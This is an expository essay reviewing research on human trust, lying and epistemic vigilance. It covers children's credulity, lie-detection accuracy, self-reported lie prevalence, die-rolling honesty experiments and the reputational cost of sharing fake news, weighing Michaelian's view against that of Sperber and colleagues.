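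Listeners can know who the liars are and still not use that knowledge to decide whom to believe. Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman had ninety children watch people give advice about where a sticker was hidden. Helpers gladly gave correct advice, and "trickers" gladly gave wrong advice. Three-year-olds tended to accept everybody's advice. Four-year-olds were more doubtful, but they doubted the helpers as much as the trickers, even though other questions showed that they could tell the two apart. Only the five-year-olds consistently preferred the helpers' advice.

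Younger children keep believing someone who repeatedly deceives them. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game in which a rival always points to the empty one of two bowls and keeps the sticker if the child chooses wrongly. Three-year-olds didn't learn to pick the other bowl in ten rounds, although they saw each time where the sticker had been. A similar difficulty may explain why they are so bad at hide-and-seek. Many announce where they are going to hide, or tell the other player where to hide.

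Mascaro and Morin think that three-year-olds simply expect people to communicate honestly, and that they revise this expectation as they become more independent and deal more with other children. They doubt the alternative explanation that small children can't stop themselves from accepting a confident assertion, because three-year-olds reject a single confident speaker who contradicts what they can see, and because five studies found no robust link between children's self-control and their vigilance towards deception. Small children also seem able to think about other people's beliefs, since eighteen-month-olds already expect someone to drop a false belief on hearing the truth.

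If so, small children should do better when the misleading signal isn't ordinary speech or pointing. Mascaro and Sperber (2019), in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, tested this with a hiding game in which a malevolent informant marked a box with an unfamiliar signal. Three- and four-year-olds did learn to avoid that box. They can evidently treat a signal as a reason to look elsewhere, so their trouble seems to be with familiar signals such as speech and pointing. *Living in a digital ecology* reports the related finding that three- and four-year-olds judged robots and voice assistants by their past accuracy but tended to trust people even after those people had been wrong.

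Children check for ignorance and error early on, and even at 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly. But for a year or more after that, they trust people with almost no guard against lies. This complicates the claim that trust depends on vigilance. Children's trust is probably safe because the adults who look after them have little to gain from deceiving them. People who trade with strangers don't have that protection, so children's early trust doesn't show that adults could do without vigilance.

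### Adults look for a motive

Adults form an impression of a speaker quickly. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each person was. Sperber and colleagues report that the answers correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had unlimited time. This shows that first impressions are stable, but not that they are right. A speaker's manner is also a poor guide to whether he is lying, so it makes more sense to ask what he stands to gain.

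Listeners do consider a speaker's interests, at least financial ones. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, cite surveys in Germany, Sweden and Australia in which people found research less credible when companies had paid for it or carried it out. In earlier experiments, people rated a scientist as less honest and more manipulative if they heard that he worked as a lobbyist.

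To test whether suspicion also makes people think harder about the evidence, Gierth and Bromme used a kind of table that most people misread. The following example shows how many patients recovered on each of two drugs.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Got better | 98 | 63 |
| Did not get better | 49 | 21 |

Three quarters of the patients who took drug B got better, compared with two thirds of those who took drug A. Drug A seems better because 98 is the largest number in the table. In earlier studies, only 30 to 40 per cent of people read such tables correctly, which is worse than guessing.

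In the experiment, German participants read about a proposal to ban chocolate milk from school canteens. They saw a table of results on chocolate milk and memory, and a tweet from a man who said that the results supported his view, although they contradicted it. Each participant read that he was a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer, a spokesman for a public health insurer, or a university scientist. For each role, he praised chocolate milk to half of the participants and criticised it to the other half.

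When the speaker was a lobbyist, participants read the table more accurately if he praised chocolate milk than if he criticised it. Whether he praised or criticised it made no such difference when he was a scientist or spoke for the insurer. Participants who realised that he had misrepresented the results trusted him less in every role, but they saw a deliberate attempt to deceive only when he was the lobbyist.

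This is roughly how vigilance ought to work. A lobbyist who attacks his own employer's product has no obvious reason to lie, so listeners have less need to check his figures. But the insurer's spokesman also had a possible motive, since a ban on an unhealthy drink might suit him, and participants read the table no better when he argued for a ban. People may become wary only when a motive is obvious, though one lobbyist in one dispute is fairly weak evidence for a general rule.

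Experiments with verbal arguments have found similar effects. Gierth and Bromme describe experiments in which Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez gave people short deductions, such as "some married people are skiers, all skiers are tennis players, so some tennis players are married", and asked whether the conclusion followed. People were better at spotting invalid conclusions from a corrupt politician than from a respected member of the community. They also did better when the speaker was a mechanic than when he was a psychology professor. When Boucher repeated the comparison of expert and non-expert, she found the difference only among people who scored low on a test of how readily they engage in effortful reasoning, presumably because the others checked the logic regardless of who was speaking.

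### People give their own opinion extra weight

Most advice comes from people with no particular reason to mislead, but listeners discount that too. In a typical experiment, people estimate a quantity, see another person's estimate and then give a final answer. In *Advice taking in decision making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events. On average, participants moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards the adviser's date. They gave their own opinion more than twice the weight of the advice, a habit known as egocentric discounting.

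Giving a stranger's estimate less weight than one's own loses fairly little accuracy, even though a stranger who took part in the same experiment is on average just as likely to be right. If two people's errors are independent and equally large, averaging their estimates halves the average squared error. Moving only 30 per cent of the way towards the other person's estimate reduces it by 42 per cent (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The cautious participant therefore gets more than four fifths of the available benefit and is less exposed if the adviser turns out to be hopeless.

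Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people favour their own estimates because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. They also found that participants changed how much weight they gave an adviser as they learned how good the advice was, and that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. In *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first estimate, and that those who knew more about the subject discounted it more.

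These findings all fit the coherence-checking account. Advice that is far from a listener's own estimate conflicts with more of what she believes, and someone who knows a lot has more beliefs for it to conflict with. But vanity would also make people cling to their own answers, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from discounting alone. Discounting also doesn't show that people suspect deception, because the advisers had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. If people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons, the obvious remedy is for advisers to give them.

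### Arguments get past a listener's doubts

Speakers can use listeners' concern for coherence to persuade them. In another of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she just says so. She says instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed this himself, and if he hasn't, he will probably take her word for it. A girlfriend there would be a plausible explanation for the visits. Andy doesn't have to trust Barbara's judgement about Steve, because he can see for himself that her conclusion fits the facts.

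Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber built a general theory on cases like this. They define reasoning narrowly, as thinking that attends to the reasons for a conclusion, which leaves out the many inferences people make without noticing. According to their argumentative theory, the main function of reasoning is social. It lets speakers produce arguments that convince vigilant listeners, and lets listeners judge arguments so that only good ones convince them. Most psychologists had assumed that reasoning exists to help individuals correct their intuitions and make better decisions on their own.

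They argue that people are surprisingly bad at reasoning if its purpose is individual thinking. People fail simple logical problems and show a strong confirmation bias, meaning that they look for evidence in favour of what they already think. This bias is a serious defect in a solitary thinker who wants the truth, but it is useful to a speaker who wants to convince someone, and the listener can supply arguments for the other side.

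If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should reason better when they argue with one another than when they think alone. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in *Collaborative reasoning* (1998) with a logic puzzle called the selection task. In a standard version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In the study, 9 per cent of the students who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of the groups of five or six students who discussed the problem.

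Groups solved the selection task far more often than one would expect if they simply adopted their most common first answer. Only one student in eleven got it right alone, so the correct answer would almost always have lost a vote. The most likely explanation is that students who saw the point could explain it to the rest. This was easier because one person can demonstrate the task's answer to another, which is rarely possible in arguments about politics or a neighbour's motives.

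The main objection to the theory is that how well people reason now doesn't show why reasoning evolved. Reasoning might have evolved to help individuals plan and solve problems, and still work better in groups because other people notice mistakes we miss in our own work. Confirmation bias might come from an attachment to existing beliefs that is unrelated to persuasion. Mercier and Sperber can answer that their theory predicts both the bias and its correction in groups, while defenders of the traditional view have to explain the bias away. This makes the theory attractive, but it doesn't settle what reasoning evolved for. The claim that matters for testimony, that listeners can often recognise a good argument even if they couldn't have produced it, is more modest and better supported.

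### Do people believe first and check later?

Everything so far assumes that a listener can understand a statement without believing it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued instead that people automatically accept whatever they understand, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort and may never happen. If he is right, vigilance works only after a false belief has formed.

In 1990 Gilbert and colleagues asked people to learn some words of Hopi, a Native American language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them while they were taking in that word. Later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say which were true. Gilbert reasoned that if people start out neutral about a sentence, distraction should make them misremember true and false sentences equally often.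 If they start out believing it, distraction should mainly make them remember false sentences as true, which is what happened.

Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care about the sentences in Gilbert's experiment. A participant can't do anything with the information that a Monishna is not a star. They compare reading these sentences to overhearing a radio report of a result in a sport one doesn't follow. A listener has no reason to doubt the result, and if forced to guess whether it was true, she would probably say yes, since people don't usually announce results at random. Gilbert's participants may have been guessing in the same way when they couldn't remember whether a sentence had been labeled true or false.

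Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) therefore ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false. For example, learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false suggests a lot about Patrick. Sperber and colleagues report that participants did not automatically accept statements of this kind.

Participants in Gilbert's experiment had no beliefs about Monishnas, so they could not check the claims against what they already knew. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, used assertions on which participants did have relevant knowledge, and found that people could reject the false ones even when a second task competed for their attention. In a further experiment, participants had to respond to words in a way that did not depend on whether a sentence was true. They still found it harder to give a positive response just after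 a false sentence, which suggests that they had noticed the falsehood without trying to.

In *Plausibility matters*, a preregistered study, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment and varied how plausible the sentences were. Gilbert's bias towards "true" did not hold for the implausible sentences, which distracted participants tended to remember as false. This is hard to reconcile with his theory, because if people accept every sentence before they evaluate it, its plausibility should make no difference at that stage.

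Gilbert's view also has a conceptual problem. He allowed that people examine a claim critically when circumstances give them a reason to, but Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognise those circumstances unless they were already paying some attention to the risk of being misinformed.

Part of his finding still holds. When people know nothing about a subject and have no stake in it, they tend to treat a statement as true, and they may remember it as true even after someone has told them otherwise. This truth bias matters in practice because people hear many things they know little about. Repetition can strengthen the bias. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that understanding a statement always means believing it first.

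Sperber and colleagues are willing to accept this limited bias. They suggest it may be a side effect of the trust listeners adopt to understand one another, and they point out that it need not be irrational, since most communication is probably honest. They add that communication is honest partly because listeners are vigilant, but Michaelian thinks this explanation is largely backwards.

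## Does the listener's vigilance or the speaker's honesty keep speech reliable?

Michaelian gives speakers "the lion's share" of the credit for reliable testimony. On his view, listeners can safely believe people because most speakers are honest anyway. His argument starts from measurements of how often people lie and how often listeners notice.

### How often people lie

The best-known figures on how often people lie come from a diary study by DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), *Lying in Everyday Life*. For a week, 77 students and 70 people from the local community recorded every conversation of ten minutes or more. They also recorded every lie, however small, including those told in shorter conversations. A lie meant any intentional attempt to mislead, except answering "fine" to "How are you?" The students reported an average of 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97, or roughly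 one lie for every three conversations among students and one for every five among community members. One student and six community members reported no lies that week.

Many of the lies were mild, such as one participant telling a woman that her muffins were the best ever. About a quarter of the lies in each group expressed a warmer feeling or opinion than the speaker really had, and no more than 3 per cent expressed a colder one.

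But an average of one or two lies a day doesn't describe most people. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, as part of an online survey on unrelated topics. The average was 1.65, but 60 per cent of respondents reported no lies, and about 5 per cent told half of all the lies. DePaulo's student diaries had a milder version of the same skew, and Serota and Levine (2014) later found it in Britain. Over a week, though, most of the 60 per cent would presumably have reported a lie or two, as nearly all of DePaulo's participants did.

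Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021), in *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence*, followed 632 people for 91 days and recorded 116,366 lies, about two per person per day. According to HealthDay, three quarters of the participants told at most two lies a day, while the top 1 per cent told more than 15. Lies made up about 7 per cent of what participants communicated, and almost nine in ten were white lies. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation, and day-to-day changes within each person accounted for the rest.

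All of these figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. People may hide embarrassing lies and forget trivial ones, and keeping a diary may make them lie less. Serota and colleagues point out that people usually admit to less in questionnaires than in diaries, yet their survey found a higher average than earlier diary studies did. Serota and Levine add that another team found self-reported lying to correlate with other measures of it. One respondent claimed to have told 53 lies in a day, and because so few people account for so much of the total, a handful of joke answers could shift the average considerably. The finding that most people seldom lie is more reliable than any of the averages.

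Even if it is right, it doesn't show that people are honest when the truth would hurt their interests. People lie mostly when the truth is a problem for them, and they have no reason to lie about most of what they say in a day. A used-car seller may tell the truth about the mileage, the previous owner and the way to the motorway, and still cost the buyer money by lying about the gearbox.

### Why liars are hard to spot

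In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch recorded statements by strangers, often half of them true and half false, and judge which are true. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review put their average accuracy at about 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Michaelian cites almost the same figure from a survey by the psychologist Aldert Vrij.

Lies are hard to detect partly because liars don't behave very differently from anyone else. In a study covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. Vrij found 46 studies that had tested this. In five of them liars looked away more than truth-tellers, in six they looked away less, and in the other 35 there was no relationship. Liars' voices tend to differ in pitch, and lies tend to be shorter and less plausible than honest statements, but many of these differences are small.

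Some researchers object that the experiments are too hard, because people in ordinary life know one another and can learn a friend's habits. Vrij answers that people don't do noticeably better with those they are close to. Training and police experience don't seem to help much either.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks lie-detection scores are low yet steady because a few liars are so transparent that nearly everyone catches them, while people can do little better than guess about the rest. Suppose a class averages 55 on a test of 100 true-or-false questions, with hardly any difference between pupils. Each pupil may have learned a tenth of the material and guessed the rest. Or ten questions may have been so easy that nobody could miss them, and the other 90 so hard that everybody guessed. Levine's account of lie detection matches the second possibility.

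If about one liar in eight gave themselves away, that would be enough to explain Bond and DePaulo's judges' whole advantage over chance. The judges recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because their truth bias led them to call more than half of the lies honest. If 13 per cent of liars gave themselves away, and judges guessed about everyone else and called 61 per cent of them honest, they would catch the 13 per cent, plus 39 per cent of the remaining 87 per cent by luck, which comes to 47 per cent of the lies.

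Levine has built a broader account on this, called truth-default theory. On his account, people tell the truth unless they have a reason not to, and listeners believe them without even considering deception until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive or a strange manner. The theory implies that laboratory experiments, with their equal numbers of truths and lies, put listeners in an unusual situation. If a share *p* of statements is honest, the accuracy of Bond and DePaulo's judges is

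0.61*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*) = 0.47 + 0.14*p*,

which rises as honesty becomes more common. The table compares these judges with a listener who believes everyone and with one who believes everyone except transparent liars.

| Share of statements that are honest | Judges as in the laboratory | Believes everyone | Believes all but transparent liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% right | 10% right | 22% right |
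| 50% | 54% right | 50% right | 57% right |
| 75% | 58% right | 75% right | 78% right |
| 90% | 60% right | 90% right | 91% right |

When most speakers are honest, a listener who tries to judge each statement by the speaker's manner does much worse than one who just believes people. Most of the speakers she doubts are honest, because there are many more honest speakers than liars.

### Michaelian's argument

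Michaelian's main point is that detection this weak can't turn unreliable testimony into reliable belief. Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements are honest and the rest are lies. A listener who judges like the people in the laboratory believes 549 of the honest statements and 53 of the lies, so 91 per cent of what she believes is honest. If she believed everything, 90 per cent would be. She gains that one point by rejecting 351 honest statements. A listener who believes everyone but the transparent liars also reaches 91 per cent, and she believes all 900 honest statements. But if only half of the statements were honest, neither listener could get above about 54 per cent.

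Michaelian argues that listeners can't be deceived too often, because communication has lasted. Since they are bad at detecting lies, he infers that they are protected by speakers not lying very much. The diary studies also suggest this, but he admits that they are too limited to settle the matter by themselves, so his argument depends largely on the inference from poor detection.

He argues against the claim that listeners have quick, automatic and always active mechanisms that catch dishonesty. He separates two versions of this claim. In the stronger version, communication would collapse without vigilance. In the weaker one, communication would survive, but listeners who filtered out some of the lies would do better. He notes that even the weaker version holds only if the benefits of monitoring outweigh its drawbacks. Monitoring takes attention, and questioning a friend closely is unpleasant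 and may offend her. He accepts only a modest kind of vigilance, in which listeners normally believe people but start to think consciously about deception when a speaker behaves oddly. He expects listeners to judge well on those rare occasions.

Michaelian also thinks the experiments on children prove less than Sperber and colleagues suppose. In Mascaro and Sperber's studies, the experimenters told the children that a puppet was mean or was a "big liar" who always told lies. In the study by Clément and colleagues, the children heard that one puppet gave strange answers and then watched it do so. The experiments show what children do once they have evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy, but not whether they can identify one whom nobody has pointed out. Michaelian thinks this matters because people have direct evidence about a speaker's trustworthiness in only a minority of their dealings.

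He is right about what the experiments show, but he may underestimate how often people have that sort of evidence. The one-to-one conversations DePaulo recorded involved an average of only 15 partners per student per week. Someone who talks mainly to the same 15 people will know a good deal about which of them exaggerate. A child who stops believing a known liar has an ability she will need every day at school, even if she can't tell from a stranger's face whether he is lying.

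If listeners don't keep speakers honest by catching their lies, something else must. Michaelian argues that lying has social, emotional and cognitive deterrents. Liars suffer socially when others find them out. They also feel discomfort at breaking a norm that most people absorbed when they were young. Finally, lying takes mental effort, a deterrent he calls crucial. The discomfort and the effort would discourage lying even if nobody ever found out.

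### Is lying hard work?

Lying is likely to take more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to hold back the true answer, which comes to mind by itself, and invent something consistent with what the listener already knows. *Telling Lies* adds that there is usually only one truth but many possible lies, and choosing among them takes time. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, cite a meta-analysis of 114 studies with 3,307 participants, in which people answered faster when telling the truth than when lying.

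This difference varies with circumstances. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) notes earlier evidence that practice can make lying easier, and *When deception becomes easy* cites recent theories that lying isn't always harder than telling the truth. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from instructed lies, in which an experimenter tells participants to lie about simple questions. The participants don't have to decide whether to lie and usually have no one to convince, so these experiments may leave out some of the effort of real lying. The experiments also leave out cases in which the truth is harder to say, such as telling a friend that her novel is dull.

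The diary study by DePaulo and colleagues fits poorly with Michaelian's argument here. Participants reported planning their lies very little and not worrying much about being caught. They did, however, find conversations that included lies somewhat less pleasant than others. This may mean that lying was emotionally taxing, but people may also lie more when a conversation is already going badly.

The main difficulty is that lying may take too little effort to deter a speaker who has much to gain, which is when listeners most need a safeguard. Having to answer more slowly and concentrate a little harder might well put people off pointless lies, and so help to explain why most talk is true. But the used-car seller has several hundred pounds at stake, and "never had any trouble with it" is easy to invent.

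### Honesty when nobody can check

Conscience may keep speakers honest better than effort does. Economists have tested this by giving people a chance to lie for money when no one could expose them. In Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), one player knew how two options would divide some money and told a second player, truthfully or not, which would earn her more. The second player then chose an option, without learning what the other would have paid. When a lie gained the first player $1 and cost the second $1, 36 per cent of players lied. When the same gain cost the second player $10, only 17 per cent lied. When the gain and the loss were both $10, 52 per cent lied. Other participants, who could pick the selfish division without lying, did so more often. Evidently many people dislike lying itself, but how much this deters them depends on the stakes for both parties.

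Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi also removed the victim's choice. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), 389 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. The experimenters couldn't tell who had lied, but they knew that each number should come up about 17 per cent of the time. Instead, 35 per cent reported a five, 27 per cent a four and only 6.4 per cent a six. Nobody had a reason to report a six falsely, so the people who did report one were presumably honest. About one in six honest people rolls a six, so honest people made up about six times that share, or 39 per cent, of the whole group. Some of the rest falsely reported a five, and others lied but claimed only a four.

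In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined many experiments in which people could lie for money, with more than 44,000 participants in total. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have made by lying. Shalvi and colleagues report that a significant fraction of people resist even a single lie worth €150. People lie more, though, when somebody else benefits or when they have an excuse. In one experiment, participants rolled a die three times but had to report the first roll. They lied more than people who rolled only once, apparently because seeing a higher number on a later roll made the false report feel less like an invention.

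These results partly support Michaelian. Listeners' vigilance can't be the immediate reason someone reports a six from under a paper cup, so at least some human honesty occurs without it. Lying seems to cause emotional discomfort, and for some people the discomfort is great.

But the same experiments show that testimony can be unreliable when only conscience keeps people from lying. About 17 per cent of people in the die experiment would have rolled a five, but 35 per cent reported one, so more than half of the reported fives were probably false. This happened even though most participants didn't lie as much as they could have. When liars all have a reason to say the same thing, as sellers of bad cars do, that statement can be very unreliable even if speakers are moderately honest.

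Some of the people who lied stopped at four, although a five paid more. That would be odd if conscience were all that held them back. They may have wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves, or they may have worried that a five would look suspicious. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond conclude that people care both about being honest and about being seen as honest. The second motive makes sense only for someone used to being judged by others. Shalvi and colleagues point out that most of these experiments study people who are alone and face no risk of punishment, whereas outside the laboratory the chance of exposure is rarely zero.

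### Does finding out later count as vigilance?

Defenders of vigilance can accept nearly all the lie-detection research, since they think listeners judge mostly by motive and plausibility rather than by a speaker's manner. An experiment with recorded strangers removes most of these cues, because the judge usually can't see a motive, has no history with the speaker and knows nothing about the subject. If the situation is the same for every speaker, such experiments can hardly show whether people adjust their trust to it, though Michaelian takes them as strong evidence that people don't. The participants who checked a lobbyist's figures more carefully when he praised his own industry's product were adjusting their trust to the situation.

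Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, takes a middle position. He agrees that people are much worse at detecting deception than they think, but argues that trust could hardly have survived if people trusted everyone equally. They are more careful when more is at stake and when the speaker might gain by deceiving them. Most people ignore unsolicited offers from Nigerian princes, for example. He thinks this monitoring has to stay in the background because deliberate checking destroys trust. For example, a parent who installs cameras to watch a friend babysit doesn't trust that friend.

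People still trust one another even though they can't spot liars. Levy infers that listeners must be discriminating in some other way, while Michaelian infers that speakers must be honest. Either explanation could account for the survival of trust, so we can't tell from that fact alone which is right.

In one of Levy's cases, from July 2020, a neuroscientist announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of COVID-19 after her university made her teach in person. Other academics had followed the professor's account and believed what she said about her life. Under pressure, the neuroscientist soon admitted that she had invented the professor, though nobody had caught the lie by being good at reading liars. There had been odd details, such as stock photographs and an appeal for donations that gave the neuroscientist's payment account. Levy argues that these looked suspicious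 only afterwards, since a vulnerable person hiding her identity might have done the same, and that anyone wary enough to reject this professor would have rejected many real ones.

Michaelian doesn't count this as vigilance. He accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from what others tell them, and that exposed liars lose credibility. But he calls this "a normal sensitivity to evidence" and reserves "vigilance" for detecting deception as it happens. By his definition, the buyer isn't vigilant if she believes the seller, hears the gearbox slip the next morning and then warns her friends. Sperber and colleagues' definition is broader and seems to include remembering who misled you.

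This part of the dispute is about a word, but the role of later discovery in keeping speakers honest is a question of fact. If a speaker's manner were the only evidence, listeners would suspect honest speakers 39 per cent of the time and liars 47 per cent. By the deterrence condition worked out earlier, lying would then be worthwhile unless the speaker stood to lose more than twelve times what he gained. Later evidence separates liars from honest people much better, because a broken gearbox is stronger evidence of a lie than an averted gaze. Most of the social penalties Michaelian lists therefore come from listeners who find out, remember and react. Sperber and colleagues can say that speakers are honest largely because they expect this, so a low rate of lying is what working vigilance would produce and doesn't show that vigilance is useless.

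Michaelian has two answers. The threat of exposure is patchy, because listeners can't check many claims even later and often forget who told them something, so he needs the emotional and cognitive strain of lying, which doesn't depend on exposure. He also thinks that people who know a speaker has lied but go on relying on him are exceptions. Kashy and DePaulo (1996), in *Who Lies?*, give some reason to doubt that, since they found that the diary-keepers who lied more were more manipulative and more concerned with how they came across, but also more sociable. Frequent liars evidently still had people to talk to, although most of their lies were probably too small for anyone to punish.

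His first answer is the better one, since the die experiments show that some honesty remains even when lies can't be exposed. But Michaelian allows that social pressure can make lying feel bad, and people presumably learn this feeling partly because others have reacted badly to their lies. If so, listeners who discover lies help form the conscience that later keeps people honest even when nobody can catch them. Testing this would require observing whether people stay honest over years in a setting where nobody ever finds out, which an hour in a laboratory can't show.

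In a footnote, Michaelian adds that a strong truth bias, the tendency to believe speakers by default, may have suited our ancestors because they lived in small groups, where people could easily discover a lie afterwards. It may no longer suit people who deal with many strangers only once.

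## How does reputation keep speakers honest?

A lie discovered later hurts the liar only if people then treat him differently. Monkeys do a simple version of this. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys did not act on alarm calls from an individual that had given a series of false ones. People can also learn from others' warnings to distrust someone they have never met.

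### From a false claim to a lost customer

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes are worn out when they aren't. He suffers for it only if she finds out, remembers who told her and tells other people, and they then take their cars elsewhere.

A listener may never find out that she was lied to, because a lie usually does its harm later and in private. In ICCI's book club, Morin contrasts lying with cheating among cleaner fish, which remove parasites and dead skin from other fish. When a cleaner stops too early, other fish can see it and learn to avoid that cleaner.

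If she does find out, she may have forgotten who made the claim. People often remember a piece of information but not where they got it. If she can't recall which garage told her the brakes were unsafe, no one's reputation suffers for the lie. Blaming the wrong garage is worse, because it damages an honest mechanic's reputation, and honesty then offers less protection. There is little theory on how much people can forget before reputation stops working. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues point out in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (2021) that the standard models give everyone an unlimited memory for what others have done.

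She may also keep quiet. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as an easy but risky way to punish people, since the target may learn who talked. If she does talk, her friends may suspect a grudge, or they may have no other garage nearby.

These chances multiply. In the earlier example, the mechanic gained 10 from a lie, and each customer's future visits were worth 18 to him. Suppose half of his lies come to light and customers correctly remember the source 60 per cent of the time. He then has a 30 per cent chance of losing the customer, so his expected loss is 5.4, which is less than his gain, and lying is profitable. If she also warns four other customers, and each of them has a 50 per cent chance of leaving, the expected loss rises to 0.3 × (18 + 4 × 0.5 × 18) = 16.2, and lying is no longer profitable. But if customers remember the source only 30 per cent of the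 time, the expected loss falls to 8.1 and lying is profitable again.

### Why wary partners might produce a conscience

Few people calculate the risk to their reputation before they speak, and some tell the truth even when they know that nobody can catch them. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar, 2016) offers an evolutionary explanation based on partner choice, the idea that people benefit from choosing good partners for joint work and from being chosen by them. Skill isn't enough to make someone a good partner. Among the Martu of Western Australia, the hunters whom others chose most often were those who shared the most meat, not those who hunted best.

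Heintz and colleagues see two problems for a purely selfish person who tries to win partners by behaving well only when it benefits him. First, he will sometimes misjudge the situation, for example by cheating when he wrongly thinks nobody is watching, and one such mistake can get him excluded from the group. Second, other people look at motives as well as results. They know that someone who is generous only for his own advantage will stop when the advantage disappears, so they prefer partners who seem to care about others. If they are good enough at telling the difference, being honest is the best way to seem honest.

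On this account, people maintain their reputations largely by protecting their good opinion of themselves. They judge their own conduct as a wary partner would, and they dislike falling short even when no partner is there. As a result, they pass up some gains they could have taken safely, but they avoid rarer and more damaging mistakes.

The proposal predicts that people will tell small, believable lies that they can excuse to themselves and others. This prediction fits the die-rolling experiments described earlier, in which some people who could have claimed a five claimed a four, and people lied more when they had an excuse. Heintz and colleagues add that in a follow-up, 61 per cent of observers who didn't know the experiment would not have detected this partial lying. They argue that a simple preference for obeying rules would not produce partial lying, because someone who had decided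 to break the rule would take all the money.

The die results fit less neatly than this suggests. Reports of a five exceeded chance by about 18 percentage points and reports of a four by only about 10, so the largest possible lie seems to have been more common than the smaller one. Heintz and colleagues could reply that a five is believable, since one person in six rolls it. But if both lies support the theory, the experiment does little to test it.

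On this idea, Michaelian and Sperber could both be partly right. A person may tell the truth because lying would make her think less of herself, as Michaelian's emphasis on honest speakers suggests, and she may have that conscience because generations of wary listeners avoided people without one. Vigilance would then be the ultimate cause of honesty even where nobody is checking, which would support the thesis of *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*. In a rival evolutionary story, groups with cooperative norms outcompeted other groups, and people evolved a general preference for following norms. Experiments on how people behave today can't easily decide between the two explanations.

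### What one false story costs

The theory assumes that people penalize sources of false information, and experiments on news confirm that they do. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, had 1,040 Americans read short news stories and then rate the source. For half of them the source was an invented outlet, such as "MBI news", and for the rest it was a Facebook acquaintance, such as "Charlie". Participants read three real stories or three fake ones, either alone or followed by one story of the opposite kind. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it in future, and the researchers combined the two ratings into one measure of trust.

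A second experiment, with 1,532 participants, used political stories that favoured either the reader's own side or the other one.

| Type of story | Trust lost when a fake story followed three real ones | Trust gained when a real story followed three fake ones |
|---|---|---|
| Not political | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Favours the reader's side | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Favours the other side | 0.99 | 0.06 |

With non-political news, one fake story lowered trust in a source about three times as much as one real story raised it. The results don't show that a single fake story cancels out three real ones, because no group rated a source that had shared nothing. But a mostly accurate record wasn't enough for a good reputation, since only sources that had shared no fake news earned trust similar to what Americans in other studies gave mainstream outlets. Readers were no more forgiving when the fake story suited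 their politics.

Participants learned which stories were fake only after they had finished rating, so they had to judge for themselves. In a pre-test, people had rated the fake stories at 2.35 out of 7 for accuracy and the real ones at 4.16. The experiments therefore measured how much telling a story that looks false harms the source's reputation. A source might have suffered no harm from telling a convincing lie and considerable harm from telling a true story that sounded absurd.

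Altay and colleagues then tested whether people take this damage to their reputation into account. They asked 469 social media users how much they would want to be paid for each of 12 fake stories to be shared with their contacts. The options were nothing, $10, $100, or $1,000 or more. On average, about two thirds wanted money for any given story, even when it favoured their own side. They asked for more if the story would come from their personal account rather than an anonymous one. Since their contacts would see the same falsehood either way, the difference suggests that they were worried about their own reputations.

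A smaller experiment with 142 people, using news about COVID-19, also included real stories. On average, 71 per cent of participants wanted payment to share a fake story, but 56.5 per cent also wanted payment to share a real one. Much of the apparent reluctance to spread falsehoods was therefore reluctance to post any news, or perhaps just willingness to take money that seemed to be on offer. The sums were also hypothetical. Better evidence that reputation matters is that anonymity lowered the price people asked for sharing fake stories more than the price they asked for sharing real ones.

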